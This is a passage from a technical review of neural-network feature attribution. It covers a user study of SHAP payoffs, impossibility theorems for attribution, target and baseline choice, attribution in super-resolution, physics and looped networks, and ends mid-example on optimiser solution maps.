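The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to cases without an explanation, while clarity is relative to the average explanation.

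| How the payoff fills in missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniformly random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Case altered to obtain a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
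| Rows with a chosen model output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No payoff reliably improved accuracy or sped up the slowest decisions, although the accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. The clearest explanations came from drawing each missing value separately, which ignores relationships between columns and so can produce unrealistic combinations. People evidently can't judge from an explanation's clarity whether the calculation behind it was realistic.

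Three payoffs (average values, conditional, and altered cases) substantially increased participants' confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, in which people trust a system too much. The concern is reasonable, but participants may have become more confident without accepting more of the model's mistakes. People can also manipulate explanations of this kind, which makes unwarranted confidence in them more dangerous.

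To produce scores quickly, the researchers trained a network to imitate KernelSHAP for each payoff, which complicates the comparison between payoffs. The network identified the same top feature as KernelSHAP only 63% of the time for the conditional payoff and only 53% for the altered-cases payoff. These two payoffs increased confidence most, so participants may often have gained confidence from an explanation that put the wrong feature first.

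The researchers also tested whether standard measures of explanation quality predicted how people responded. One was a deletion test like those for saliency maps. Others checked whether the scores stayed stable after small changes to the input, or whether a few features received most of the credit. No measure was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features, which many researchers expect to be easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

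Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that these measures can't replace tests with people. The results support this for clarity and confidence, but are weaker evidence about usefulness. An accurate explanation might help an analyst by making them rightly less confident, and a measure that favoured such explanations would appear to fail this test. No payoff reliably improved decisions, so there was little benefit for the measures to predict.

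## Which of these limits hold for networks that are not classifiers?

Most of these problems also affect networks that are not classifiers. A poor baseline, an unrealistic altered input or contributions that cancel can make an attribution misleading, whatever the output represents. One limit has a mathematical proof that covers networks that return temperatures or pixel values as well as class scores. Networks with many outputs add another difficulty, because someone has to choose which number to explain.

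### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, its scores do not in general predict what would happen if an input changed, although people often read them that way. A loan applicant whose income has a positive score cannot conclude from the score alone that a higher income would help, and a developer who sees a score of zero on an X-ray's watermark cannot conclude that the network ignores it.

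Linearity here applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature. It requires each feature's score to equal the score the feature would get if the model were only that feature's function. The Shapley axiom of the same name is slightly different because it applies to sums of whole models.

For example, suppose a model has one input, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0. The table describes four such models. Each model's graph connects the listed points with straight lines.

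| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No change |
| D | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −4 | Output rises |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at the baseline, 0. Models A, B and C therefore get the same score, although each responds differently to a small increase from 2. Models A and D are identical between 1 and 3 but get opposite scores, because the score depends on the output at 0 even though the user's question is about inputs near 2.

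The general proof works the same way. It starts with any behaviour near the input and any score, then changes the model farther from the input until the baseline output produces that score. With many features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, and linearity ensures that this feature gets the same score as it would alone.

Some rising model and some falling model therefore have the same score. Any rule that uses only the score must label both models "rising" with the same probability. If it correctly labels the rising model 90% of the time, it also mislabels the falling model 90% of the time, so it distinguishes them no better than a biased coin would.

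Bilodeau and colleagues call this doing no better than guessing. Their claim is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that people who read attributions this way are wrong half the time.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem requires an input that can vary continuously around its current value and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of that input. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that behave in the chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

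None of these assumptions concerns classification. But the theorem has exceptions, and a few of them may matter more outside classification. For example, if a user knows that a model is linear, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the model's exact sensitivity to that feature. Some physical equations are linear, so a network that solves them accurately should be nearly linear.

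A baseline inside the neighbourhood is another exception. With a baseline of 3, model A would score −2 and model B would score 2, so the user could tell them apart. But the score would only compare two nearby outputs, which the user could do by running the model twice.

The gradient is also exempt, because it does not satisfy completeness. At an input of 2, it is 2 for models A and D, −2 for B and 0 for C, which is correct for all four. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always indicates whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. It does not indicate how far the trend continues, as the saturation example showed.

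The theorem limits what a user can infer from Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores, although both methods satisfy completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) misreports it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### How much this matters for trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even in a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a random value of a, the sign of the score can disagree with the slope for at least a quarter of the models. They give this as one reason to doubt that the scores will be more informative than in the worst case if training favours simple models.

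They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. Seven datasets were for classification, and the eighth was for predicting the age of a shellfish. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increasing it raised the output more than decreasing it did. They then guessed the answer from the feature's attribution score, taking a high score to mean that an increase would raise the output more. In a separate test, they used the size of the score to guess whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

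SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The rule for guessing whether to increase a feature may account for some of these failures. Even in a linear model, the sign of a score can mislead. If a feature has a positive weight and the baseline is the average, an applicant with a below-average value gets a negative score for that feature, although raising the value would raise the output. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, which fits this explanation because no value can be below its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published studies use scores this way, so the experiment is a fair test of common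 practice. The theorem itself covers every possible rule, including those that take the baseline into account.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task as a precise question and then running the model on inputs to answer it. Suppose a developer asks whether changing a feature by up to 5% ever changes the output by 1% or more, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. If the output does change by 1% at some input, it must also differ over a stretch of nearby inputs. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each random try has a 40% chance of landing in that stretch, so the chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

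The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the same test needs about 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate of 90%. Direct queries therefore suit a specific question about a few features better than a search through every pixel. The guarantee also depends on a limit on how fast the output can change, and a developer may not know that limit.

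### Choosing the number to explain

Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices, including the reference and the path from it to the input. Their framework starts from a model that outputs a single number. A network that returns an image outputs a number for every pixel, so the user must first choose a scalar to explain.

Suppose a network predicts how many degrees each of two rooms will warm. A boiler warms each room by 5 degrees. A fan moves heat from room 2 to room 1, warming room 1 by 3 degrees and cooling room 2 by 3 degrees. With both running, room 1 warms by 8 degrees and room 2 by 2. In the baseline, both are off.

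| Target scalar | Boiler's score | Fan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of room 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Warming of room 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Sum of the two | 10 | 0 |
| Room 1 minus room 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Squared error, if each room should warm by 5 | −50 | 18 |

Explaining only the sum would suggest that the fan does nothing, although it affects both rooms. The boiler's effect is missed instead if only the difference between the rooms is explained. Only the squared error shows whether each machine helps, and computing it requires knowing the desired answer. Every complete and linear method gives these same scores, because each target is a boiler part plus a fan part, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of target.

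The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the fan normally runs at this setting and we use that setting as the baseline, the fan scores zero for every target. These scores correctly explain what is unusual today, but not what warms the rooms.

### Super-resolution networks

Super-resolution networks turn a small, coarse image into a larger, more detailed one. Gu and Dong (2020), in *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, adapted Integrated Gradients to find the input pixels that matter to one part of the output. They explained the amount of edge and texture in a 16 × 16 patch, measured by adding up the changes in brightness across it. They chose this over the brightness of an output pixel, which mostly follows the brightness of the same place in the input.

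They also replaced the black baseline with a blurred copy of the input, so the image sharpens along the path instead of fading in. The resulting scores show which input pixels account for the detail that the patch gains as the image sharpens.

Gu and Dong compared 48 networks on 150 difficult images. Networks whose scores spread more widely over the image tended to reconstruct the patch more accurately, with a correlation above 0.8. Gu and Dong concluded that using information from a wider area improves performance. This is plausible, but 30 of the networks were larger and smaller versions of only two designs, and a larger network may be better for other reasons. Two well-known networks, EDSR and RRDBNet, are also a clear exception to the trend, because they were equally accurate even though RRDBNet's scores spread more than four times as widely on Gu and Dong's measure.

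In *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) later tested whether the distant pixels help. They chose a region of the output and measured how accurately a network reconstructed it. They then replaced one 8 × 8 patch of the input at a time with patches from other photographs and averaged the change in accuracy. They gave the new patches the same degradation as the original, such as coarseness or noise, so that the altered image would still resemble the images the network had learned to repair.

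For a network called RCAN, 31% of the patches helped the reconstruction on average, 21% harmed it, and the rest had no effect. In one image, adjusting a single pixel in the most harmful patch corrected the texture of the whole region. Hu and colleagues suspected that the harm came from layers that average over the entire image. When they replaced these with layers that average over smaller areas, the worst harmful effects shrank considerably. This intervention supports their explanation much better than the maps alone could.

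Hu and colleagues contrast their causal method with earlier maps, which they call correlational. That label seems unfair to Gu and Dong, whose scores also come from the network's own computation. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of target. A distant striped wall can add texture to a patch but make it less accurate, because the texture is wrong. The wall would then correctly get a large score for texture and a negative one for accuracy.

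The share of patches that help depends on the task as well as the target. When the SwinIR design performed super-resolution, 23% of patches helped, but when it removed noise, only 5% did. These results come from direct queries. The full procedure needs 512,000 runs of the network for each image, though a shortcut reduces this to about 5% of that.

### Voltage drops on a chip

Voltage drops as current flows through a chip's power wires, and designers look for hotspots where the drop is too large. In *Static IR Drop Prediction with Attention U-Net and Saliency-Based Explainability*, Zhang and Davoodi (2024) trained a network to predict a map of these drops from images of the chip's current and wiring, then used gradients to find which wires to widen.

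The target was the average predicted drop over all hotspot pixels, defined as those within 10% of the largest predicted drop. If an input worsened one hotspot and relieved another, its effects could cancel out in this average.

For each of ten real chip designs, researchers selected the 100 highest-scoring pixels, out of about 262,000, in the wiring layer with the highest scores. They lowered the resistance at those pixels by 10% to imitate wider wires and ran the network again. The number of predicted hotspot pixels fell by 18% on average. It fell by 37% when they changed 300 pixels and by 49% when they changed 500.

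For comparison, Zhang and Davoodi lowered the resistance directly at the hotspots in all nine layers. They write that the number of hotspot pixels then rose on average, but their table shows a fall of 3.75%. Either way, the network's predictions were much better when they used the gradients to choose where to intervene.

That qualification is important because the same network supplied both the gradients and the test, so the result doesn't show that the real chip would improve. A conventional circuit solver could check this by calculating the drops for the altered wiring. The check would be worth making because the network scored an average of only 0.52 at identifying the worst 10% of drops, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and only 0.33 for the design with the largest predicted improvement.

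### Networks that solve physical equations

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve physical equations. For example, one might take the temperature along a rod and return the temperature at a later time. It accepts measurements on a coarse or fine grid without retraining. The target scalar is usually the output at one query point, and the scores show how much each region of the input contributed to it.

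Ordinary Shapley values depend on the grid, because splitting a cell in two turns one feature into two. Stiller and colleagues instead use a density, a score per unit of length or area, and integrate it over a region to get that region's score. They prove that this density exists for smooth networks and connect it to Integrated Gradients.

If we reveal a very large number of tiny pieces of the input in random order, the known pieces make up about the same fraction of every region at any moment. Stiller and colleagues treat a partly known region as one whose input has moved partway from the baseline to its actual value. The whole input therefore moves at an even rate along the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows.

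OperatorSHAP trains a second network, the explainer, to produce the density in one pass instead of estimating the values afresh for every input. Each training step picks an input, a query point and a random set of cells, compares the explainer's total score for those cells with their actual payoff, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. Training takes a lot of compute, so the method saves compute overall only after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations.

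Stiller and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets of physical equations and two of simulated airflow. They compared its scores with reference values estimated from up to 300,000 runs per query. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the correlation was 0.995 on a grid of 64 cells and 0.900 on a grid of 1,024. For airflow around a wing, it was 0.737.

Integrated Gradients, which needs no explainer, did about as well on most of the equations, reaching 0.999 and 0.958 on the same two grids for Burgers' equation. Stiller and colleagues attribute this to the problems being close to additive, meaning that regions contribute almost independently of one another. The methods can differ on less additive problems. For waves in shallow water on 64 cells, OperatorSHAP had a correlation of 0.996 and Integrated Gradients had one of 0.729.

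For some of these equations, the correct attribution is also known, which is rarely true for image classifiers. In advection, a flow carries a pattern along unchanged, so the value at the query point comes from a single point upstream. OperatorSHAP gave credit to that point but assigned its largest score to the query point itself, where the input is physically irrelevant. Stiller and colleagues attribute this to connections in the neural operator that pass the input at each point straight to the output. If they are right, the attribution has revealed a fault in the network, much as the maps revealed the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag. Changing the input at the query point and running the network again would test this directly.

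The choice of target can also rule out a method. Stiller and colleagues replaced the value at the query point with a target that is 1 if the prediction is closer to its value for the full input than to its value for the baseline, and 0 otherwise. This target is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients scores every region zero. OperatorSHAP does not need gradients of the target, and its correlation with the reference was 0.990 for Burgers' equation on 64 cells. Networks that output optimal decisions can have similar jumps.

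The choice of baseline had a large effect in a problem about fluid flow through porous ground, where the input is how easily each cell lets fluid pass. A baseline of zero makes every unknown cell solid rock, so the credit goes mainly to the cells around the query point that let the flow reach it. With the sample average as the baseline, fluid can pass through unknown cells, and the credit spreads over the whole field. On 1,024 cells, the median correlation between the reference maps for the two baselines was −0.24.

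Stiller and colleagues also measured faithfulness by using the scores to predict the payoffs of random sets of cells. OperatorSHAP's scores explained 95% of the variation in payoffs with the zero baseline and 98.5% with the average baseline. A user can't choose between the baselines on this evidence, because each percentage measures only how well the scores predict payoffs computed with the same baseline.

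## Can attribution explain a network that iterates towards its answer?

Attribution can explain how an iterative network's answer depends on its inputs, but usually not how the network reached it. A network that works in many small steps may return the same outputs as one that works in a single step, and the most common attribution methods then give both the same scores. Researchers can divide the scores among the steps, but the last steps tend to get most of the credit, even if the answer was nearly finished before them.

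A division problem is small enough to show why. One program divides b by a directly. Another starts with z = 0 and repeats this step:

z ← z − 0.25(az − b)

The term in brackets is zero when z equals b/a, so z stops changing there. With a = 2 and b = 6, z takes the values 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and each step halves its distance from b/a = 3.

### Why both programs get the same scores

For direct division, the sensitivity to b is 1/a, or 0.5, and the sensitivity to a is −b/a², or −1.5. In the limit, the iterating program computes the same function, so it has the same sensitivities.

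Scores against a baseline also don't depend on how the program does the division. With a baseline of a = 1 and b = 2, the answer starts at 2, and an attribution has to divide the rise of 1 from 2 to 3. In the Shapley calculation, changing a from its baseline value lowers the answer from 2 to 1 if a is changed first, and from 6 to 3 if it is changed second. Its score is the average of −1 and −3, which is −2. The score of b is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. Integrated Gradients divides the credit differently because it changes both inputs together, and gives about −1.77 for a and 2.77 for b.

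This is an example of implementation invariance. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) argued for the principle, and Sundararajan and colleagues trace it to the chain rule. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps in a calculation, and the overall derivative is the same whichever intermediate quantities are used. Integrated Gradients has this property because it only adds up gradients. Shapley values have it if the coalition payoff is computed from the network's outputs, since the calculation then never uses anything inside the network.

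However, the two programs must also give the same outputs for the altered inputs that the method uses. After ten steps, the iterating program outputs 2.997 for the actual input and appears to have settled. But when a = 1, each step removes only a quarter of the remaining distance, so the output for the baseline is still 1.887 instead of 2. The Shapley values after ten steps are therefore −1.78 and 2.89. Anyone who stops a network as soon as its answer for the actual input settles could make the same mistake, and can check for it by running the altered inputs longer.

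Explaining unfinished answers does reveal something about the procedure. After one step, z is 0.25b whatever a is, so its sensitivity to a is 0. The sensitivity is −0.375 after two steps and −0.75 after three, whereas direct division gives −1.5 in one step. This is consistent with implementation invariance because the outputs after one, two and three steps are different functions. This approach works only if the intermediate states can be read as answers, which is doubtful for a network trained only to get the final answer right.

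### Methods that depend on the implementation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are exceptions. They replace derivatives with shares and ratios, which generally don't combine the way derivatives do, so rewriting the layers can change the scores.

Attribution scores can change when a network computes the same output differently, but the change doesn't necessarily help explain the new procedure. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) starts with an image classifier in which some regions have no connection to the class score. It then inserts a layer that brings in signals from those regions in pairs that cancel out, so the output never changes. One common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit only to units with a positive contribution, so it ignores the negative half of each pair and moves nearly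 all of the attribution to regions that can't affect the output.

DeepLIFT also has trouble with networks that multiply their internal signals, as the division program does when it computes az. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that DeepLIFT then loses completeness and fails to produce meaningful results on some recurrent networks. Suppose a network multiplies 2 by 3 and the baseline is all zeros. If each input's score is its derivative times its change, both inputs score 6, and the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated Gradients gives each input 3.

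### Dividing a sensitivity among the steps

An iterative network usually reads its input again at every step, so a change in the input enters the calculation many times. Let x be the input and zₜ the state after step t. Let Eₜ be the effect on zₜ of a small change in x at step t alone, and let Jₜ be the effect on zₜ of a small change in the state before it. Jₜ is called a Jacobian, and it is a matrix if the state contains many numbers. The sensitivity after T steps is:

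dz_T/dx = Σₜ (J_T × … × Jₜ₊₁) × Eₜ

Each term tracks the effect of reading the input at one step through to the end. Eₜ describes how that reading changes the state at step t, and the later Jacobians describe how the remaining steps transform that change.

In the division program, the Jacobian is 1 − 0.25a, which is 0.5 at every step. The effect of reading a is −0.25 times the state before the step. This table breaks down the sensitivity to a after four steps.

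| Step | State before the step | Effect of reading a | Factor from later steps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 0.25 | −0.094 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −0.563 | 0.5 | −0.281 |
| 4 | 2.625 | −0.656 | 1 | −0.656 |

The contributions add up to −1.031. The last step accounts for 64% of this, although it moves the answer by only 0.19. The first step moves the answer by 1.5, halfway to 3, and contributes nothing.

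An iteration contracts if each step shrinks the difference between any two states, and this one halves it. If the program used the wrong value of *a* at step 2 and the right value afterwards, the later steps would undo most of the error. The small contribution of step 2 therefore correctly measures its influence on the final answer, but it doesn't show where the computation was done.

After many steps, z is close to 3 and each reading of a has an effect of −0.75. Counting back from the end, the contributions are −0.75, −0.375, −0.188 and so on, and they add up to −1.5. For any iteration that contracts to a fixed point, the same sum is:

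E × (1 + J + J² + …) = E/(1 − J)

Implicit differentiation gives this formula without following the iterations. At a fixed point, a small change in the input changes the state directly, by E per unit of input, and indirectly, by J times the state's own change. The total sensitivity s therefore satisfies s = E + Js, which gives s = E/(1 − J). With matrices, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of I − J, where I is the identity matrix. The formula is evaluated only at the final state, so the sensitivity of a fixed point gives no information about the path to it.

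The procedure does affect how the total divides among the steps. If we replace 0.25 with 0.1 in the division program, each step shrinks differences by a fifth instead of a half. The total is still −1.5, but the last step now contributes 20% of it, down from 50%. A researcher could use the last step's share to measure how strongly an iteration contracts near its end, but could learn almost nothing from it about what the first steps did.

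### Finite networks and their fixed points

Some networks, called deep equilibrium models, define their output as a fixed point. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes how they apply one layer repeatedly until the state changes by no more than a set tolerance. Training usually relies on implicit differentiation, which saves memory because it doesn't require storing the earlier states. But the solver only approximates both the fixed point and the solution to the gradient equation, so the gradient is an estimate.

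After four steps of the division program, the gradient of the calculation the computer actually ran is −1.031. The implicit formula gives −1.406 at the same unfinished state and −1.5 at the true fixed point. McCallum and colleagues treat the first kind of gradient as the exact one, since the finite calculation is the model. They designed an iteration that can be run backwards, so a program can recover the earlier states without storing them. Their language model predicted text slightly better with 8 evaluations of the layer than an earlier equilibrium model did with 30.

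They wanted to improve training, but the same choice arises in attribution. The gradient of the finite calculation explains the answer the user received. The implicit formula estimates how the answer would depend on the input if the network had converged.

### Maze solvers that recover from an erased state

The maze network in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* uses recall, which feeds the maze back in at every iteration. The researchers also trained it to continue from states it had reached after a random number of iterations, which discouraged it from learning behaviour specific to any one iteration. Networks with both recall and this training solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes after training only on 9 × 9 mazes, while networks without recall solved none.

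After 50 iterations, when a network with recall had already solved a 13 × 13 maze, the researchers replaced its entire internal state with zeros, and the network solved the maze again. In another test, they inserted the state from 50 iterations of work on a different maze. The network still solved every maze it was given, in about 29 iterations on average, compared with 22 from a normal start. Networks without recall never recovered from this swap.

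These interventions are good evidence that the final answer depends on the maze and hardly at all on the starting state, so an attribution to the maze's pixels leaves out little that affects the answer. But if the network can spend 50 iterations on the wrong maze and still finish with the right solution, we can't learn much from the final answer about what those iterations did.

Recovery time is more informative about the procedure. The researchers trained similar networks on prefix sums, in which each output records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They flipped one input bit after the network had finished. Recovery time was longest for bits near the beginning of the string and fell linearly for bits closer to the end. We would expect this if a correction travels along the string at a constant speed.

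Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, investigated which algorithm the published maze network had learned. They tested whether it was dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off dead ends until only the route is left. Any correct algorithm returns the same route in a maze without loops, but when a maze has loops, dead-end filling leaves them in its answer, and so did the network. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling, including its mistakes, on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes.

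The network stops matching dead-end filling when the starting square has more than one open neighbour, which never happened in training. Dead-end filling solves such mazes, but the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it learned dead-end filling only approximately. They found this from inputs and outputs alone, by choosing mazes on which different algorithms give different answers. Attribution scores for ordinary mazes would have been a poor substitute, because many algorithms depend on the same walls.

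They also found that the network usually doesn't reach a fixed point, contrary to what the original experiments suggested. After 3,000 iterations, its state alternated between two points on most mazes. It didn't settle on a single point for any maze of 19 × 19 or larger in their main analysis. The network still solved all of those mazes, so accuracy doesn't seem to suffer, but the implicit formula for a single step doesn't apply to a state that never settles. A user could apply the formula to two steps at a time if the pair of steps contracts.

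Training the same design again can also produce a much worse solver. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) reports results from ten training runs of one design on 24 × 24 mazes, tested on 124 × 124 mazes. Accuracy averaged 91%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. On a version with thinner walls and paths, accuracy averaged 43%. A procedure found in one trained network may therefore be absent from another network of the same design.

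Esteves and colleagues also plotted where the internal state of their own solver had stopped changing. In a maze where the network had to predict only the next move, the settled region spread from iteration to iteration. The prediction stayed uncertain until iteration 10, when the state near the starting square settled and the predicted move became "down". The plot suggests that information travels through the maze a short distance at a time, which a single heat map for the final move would not show.

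### What converged loops hide

Researchers often study a looped network by skipping a loop or by comparing successive loops. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, prove that such tests can be uninformative, a problem they call tail blindness. Once the state reaches a fixed point, further loops leave it unchanged, so skipping one makes no difference. The Jacobians of these loops are identical because each loop starts from the same state. Attribution graphs, which show how a network's internal features influence one another, are also identical across these loops. Tests on these loops therefore can't show what the network did before it reached the fixed point. A second version of the proof covers networks that get close to a fixed point and keep contracting.

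To see whether this matters in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks with binary strings. All were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer strings ranged from 0% to 100%. Even models that differed only in their random starting weights ranged from 10% to 95%. The usual tests didn't distinguish the models that did well on longer strings from those that did poorly. In all 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping a loop never made the answer to a solved example wrong. Successive Jacobians were similar in every model, and no measure of similarity had a correlation with accuracy on longer strings above 0.32 in absolute value.

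These experiments didn't compute scores for individual inputs, but they are relevant to any attempt to explain such a network from its last loops. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about linking the results to their proof. The state changed by less than 1% per loop over the final third of the run, which is consistent with a contracting tail but doesn't establish one.

They instead record the loop after which each part of the output stops changing. They trained further models on lists of reorderings, such as different ways to shuffle four cards. For each position in the list, the model had to return the combined effect of all the reorderings up to that point. If the time to finish stays constant as lists get longer, the model has found a shortcut. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the model is probably combining items in pairs, then pairs of pairs. If it grows in proportion to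 the length, the model works through the list in order.

The trained models worked through the list in order, at a speed set by their training. Models allowed one loop per item advanced one item per loop, those allowed half as many loops advanced two, and those allowed a quarter as many advanced four. Two models with different speeds can return the same answers for the lists that both can solve, and an attribution of the final answer is unlikely to distinguish them on those lists.

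Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern by intervention. They replaced the state at one position and loop with a state from another input and let the model continue. This caused errors only at that position and later ones, and positions that the model had already finished were unaffected by errors earlier in the list. The boundary between finished and unfinished positions moved along the list at the speed they had measured. These interventions are much stronger evidence about the procedure than the decoded answers alone.

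When a finished position's own state was replaced, one model repaired the damage almost completely, like the maze network with recall, but most kept the wrong value permanently. Late steps dominate only when the iteration contracts. In the models that kept the wrong value, the later loops don't erase what the early ones stored, so the sensitivity formula suggests that early loops could matter a great deal.

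Finishing times also helped to predict which models would succeed on longer lists. The share of a training-length list that a model finished in time had a rank correlation with later accuracy of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58 in three groups of 16 models. The similarity of successive Jacobians, which is measured from the converged loops, had correlations of −0.61 and −0.79 in the first two groups and was close to zero only in the third. These results support a weaker contrast between finishing times and measures from the converged loops than Zhang and colleagues draw.

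All the models had at most 25 million parameters and worked on artificial tasks. Even among these models, the constant speed may not always hold, since one of the graph-walking models in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* advanced mainly one node per loop on one walk and mainly two on another.

### Looped language models

Larger models also tend to converge. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models on school mathematics problems and compared each state with the one after 128 loops. Three of the models converged quickly. Each layer in the loop approached its own fixed point, so the state came to follow the same path on every loop, and the layers' attention patterns stabilised. The state of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

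Feeding the input back in at every loop seems important for stability. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models of several designs. Most were stable with the repeated input, and none were stable without it. Ouro doesn't feed its input back in, and its arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable in these tests even with the repeated input.

In a Llama model converted to use loops, the linear part of each update shrank the state by a factor of 0.48 per loop in the long run, close to the 0.5 of the division program. If only this linear part carried information from one loop to the next, about half of the influence of the repeated input would come from the last loop. But the model's nonlinear layers also carry information between loops, so the true share could be quite different.

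*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Wang and Reid averaged the Jacobian from each layer to a later one over 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying a state by this average estimates the state's effect on the later layer, which they could translate into words. One test used a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, which requires the model to work out "Italy" without seeing the word.

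In Huginn, a model that re-reads its input, the averaged Jacobians carried such content across only about two loops. Edits to the state also worked only within about two loops of the layer they were meant to influence. Yet the content itself persisted through all sixteen loops. Wang and Reid interfered with the path that feeds the input back and found that Huginn keeps recomputing the content from the input instead of storing it. The division program stays at 3 for the same reason.

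Ouro is trained to produce a readable prediction at the end of every loop, and the next loop rebuilds its internal representation from that prediction. "Italy" was present in both the second and third loops, but the averaged Jacobian did not map its representation in the second to its representation in the third. An edit had to be repeated in every remaining loop, because each loop tended to restore the original content.

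Averaging Jacobians over passages can lose information that a single passage's Jacobian would contain, because the effects may differ in direction between passages and cancel out. Wang and Reid's failed readings therefore don't prove that early loops had no influence on a particular answer. The edits are better evidence, and in Huginn they agree with the readings.

### Tracing training examples to individual loops

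The sum over steps also works for a network's weights, since a looped network uses the same weights in every loop. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find out in which loops a training example matters. It builds on TracIn, which compares the gradients with respect to the weights for a training example and a test example. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the first example should have reduced the error on the second.

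Kaissis and colleagues split the test example's gradient into one part per loop, which turns a single influence score into a series that adds up exactly to the original score. If a training example helps in early loops and hurts in late ones, its total could be close to zero even though its per-loop scores are not. To make the method practical for large models, they compress each gradient during the backward pass, which cut memory use by a factor of about 1,000 in a model with 135 million parameters.

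Kaissis and colleagues applied the method to a parity task, to Sudoku, and to a looped language model with 330 million parameters. In the language model, influence grew geometrically over the loops. They suggest that looped transformers learn to represent their own progress. That is possible, but contraction can also produce geometric growth, as it does for the contributions of *a* in the division program.

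Contraction doesn't always have this effect. The number 0.25 in the division program acts as a shared weight, and after four steps, each step contributes exactly 0.75 to the answer's sensitivity to it. The number has a larger effect in early steps, when the answer is still far from its final value, but the later halving cancels this difference. Growth over the loops therefore needs to be compared with how strongly the model contracts before anyone treats it as evidence of a sense of progress.

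Knowing in which loops a weight matters also doesn't let us change its effect in those loops alone. Zhang and colleagues used gradient attribution to select weights that mattered in a particular range of loops, then altered them. Every loop uses the altered weights, so the damage built up from loop to loop and was no greater inside the chosen range than outside it.

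## Can attribution explain the output of an optimiser?

Attribution can explain how an optimal solution depends on a problem's data, such as prices or targets. Gradients do this quickly and accurately when the solution changes smoothly with the data, but they can miss the cause entirely when the solution jumps. Shapley values can handle jumps, but computing them requires solving the problem again for each combination of inputs evaluated.

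The solution map is the function from a problem's data to its optimal solution. For a power grid, the data might be electricity demand and each generator's running cost, and the solution would be how much each generator should produce. An attribution method can treat the solution map like a network, with the data as inputs and one number from the solution as the target scalar.

### Differentiating the optimality condition

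Suppose a controller chooses a pressure p that stays near a requested pressure s without using too much energy. It minimises:

L = (p − s)² + p²

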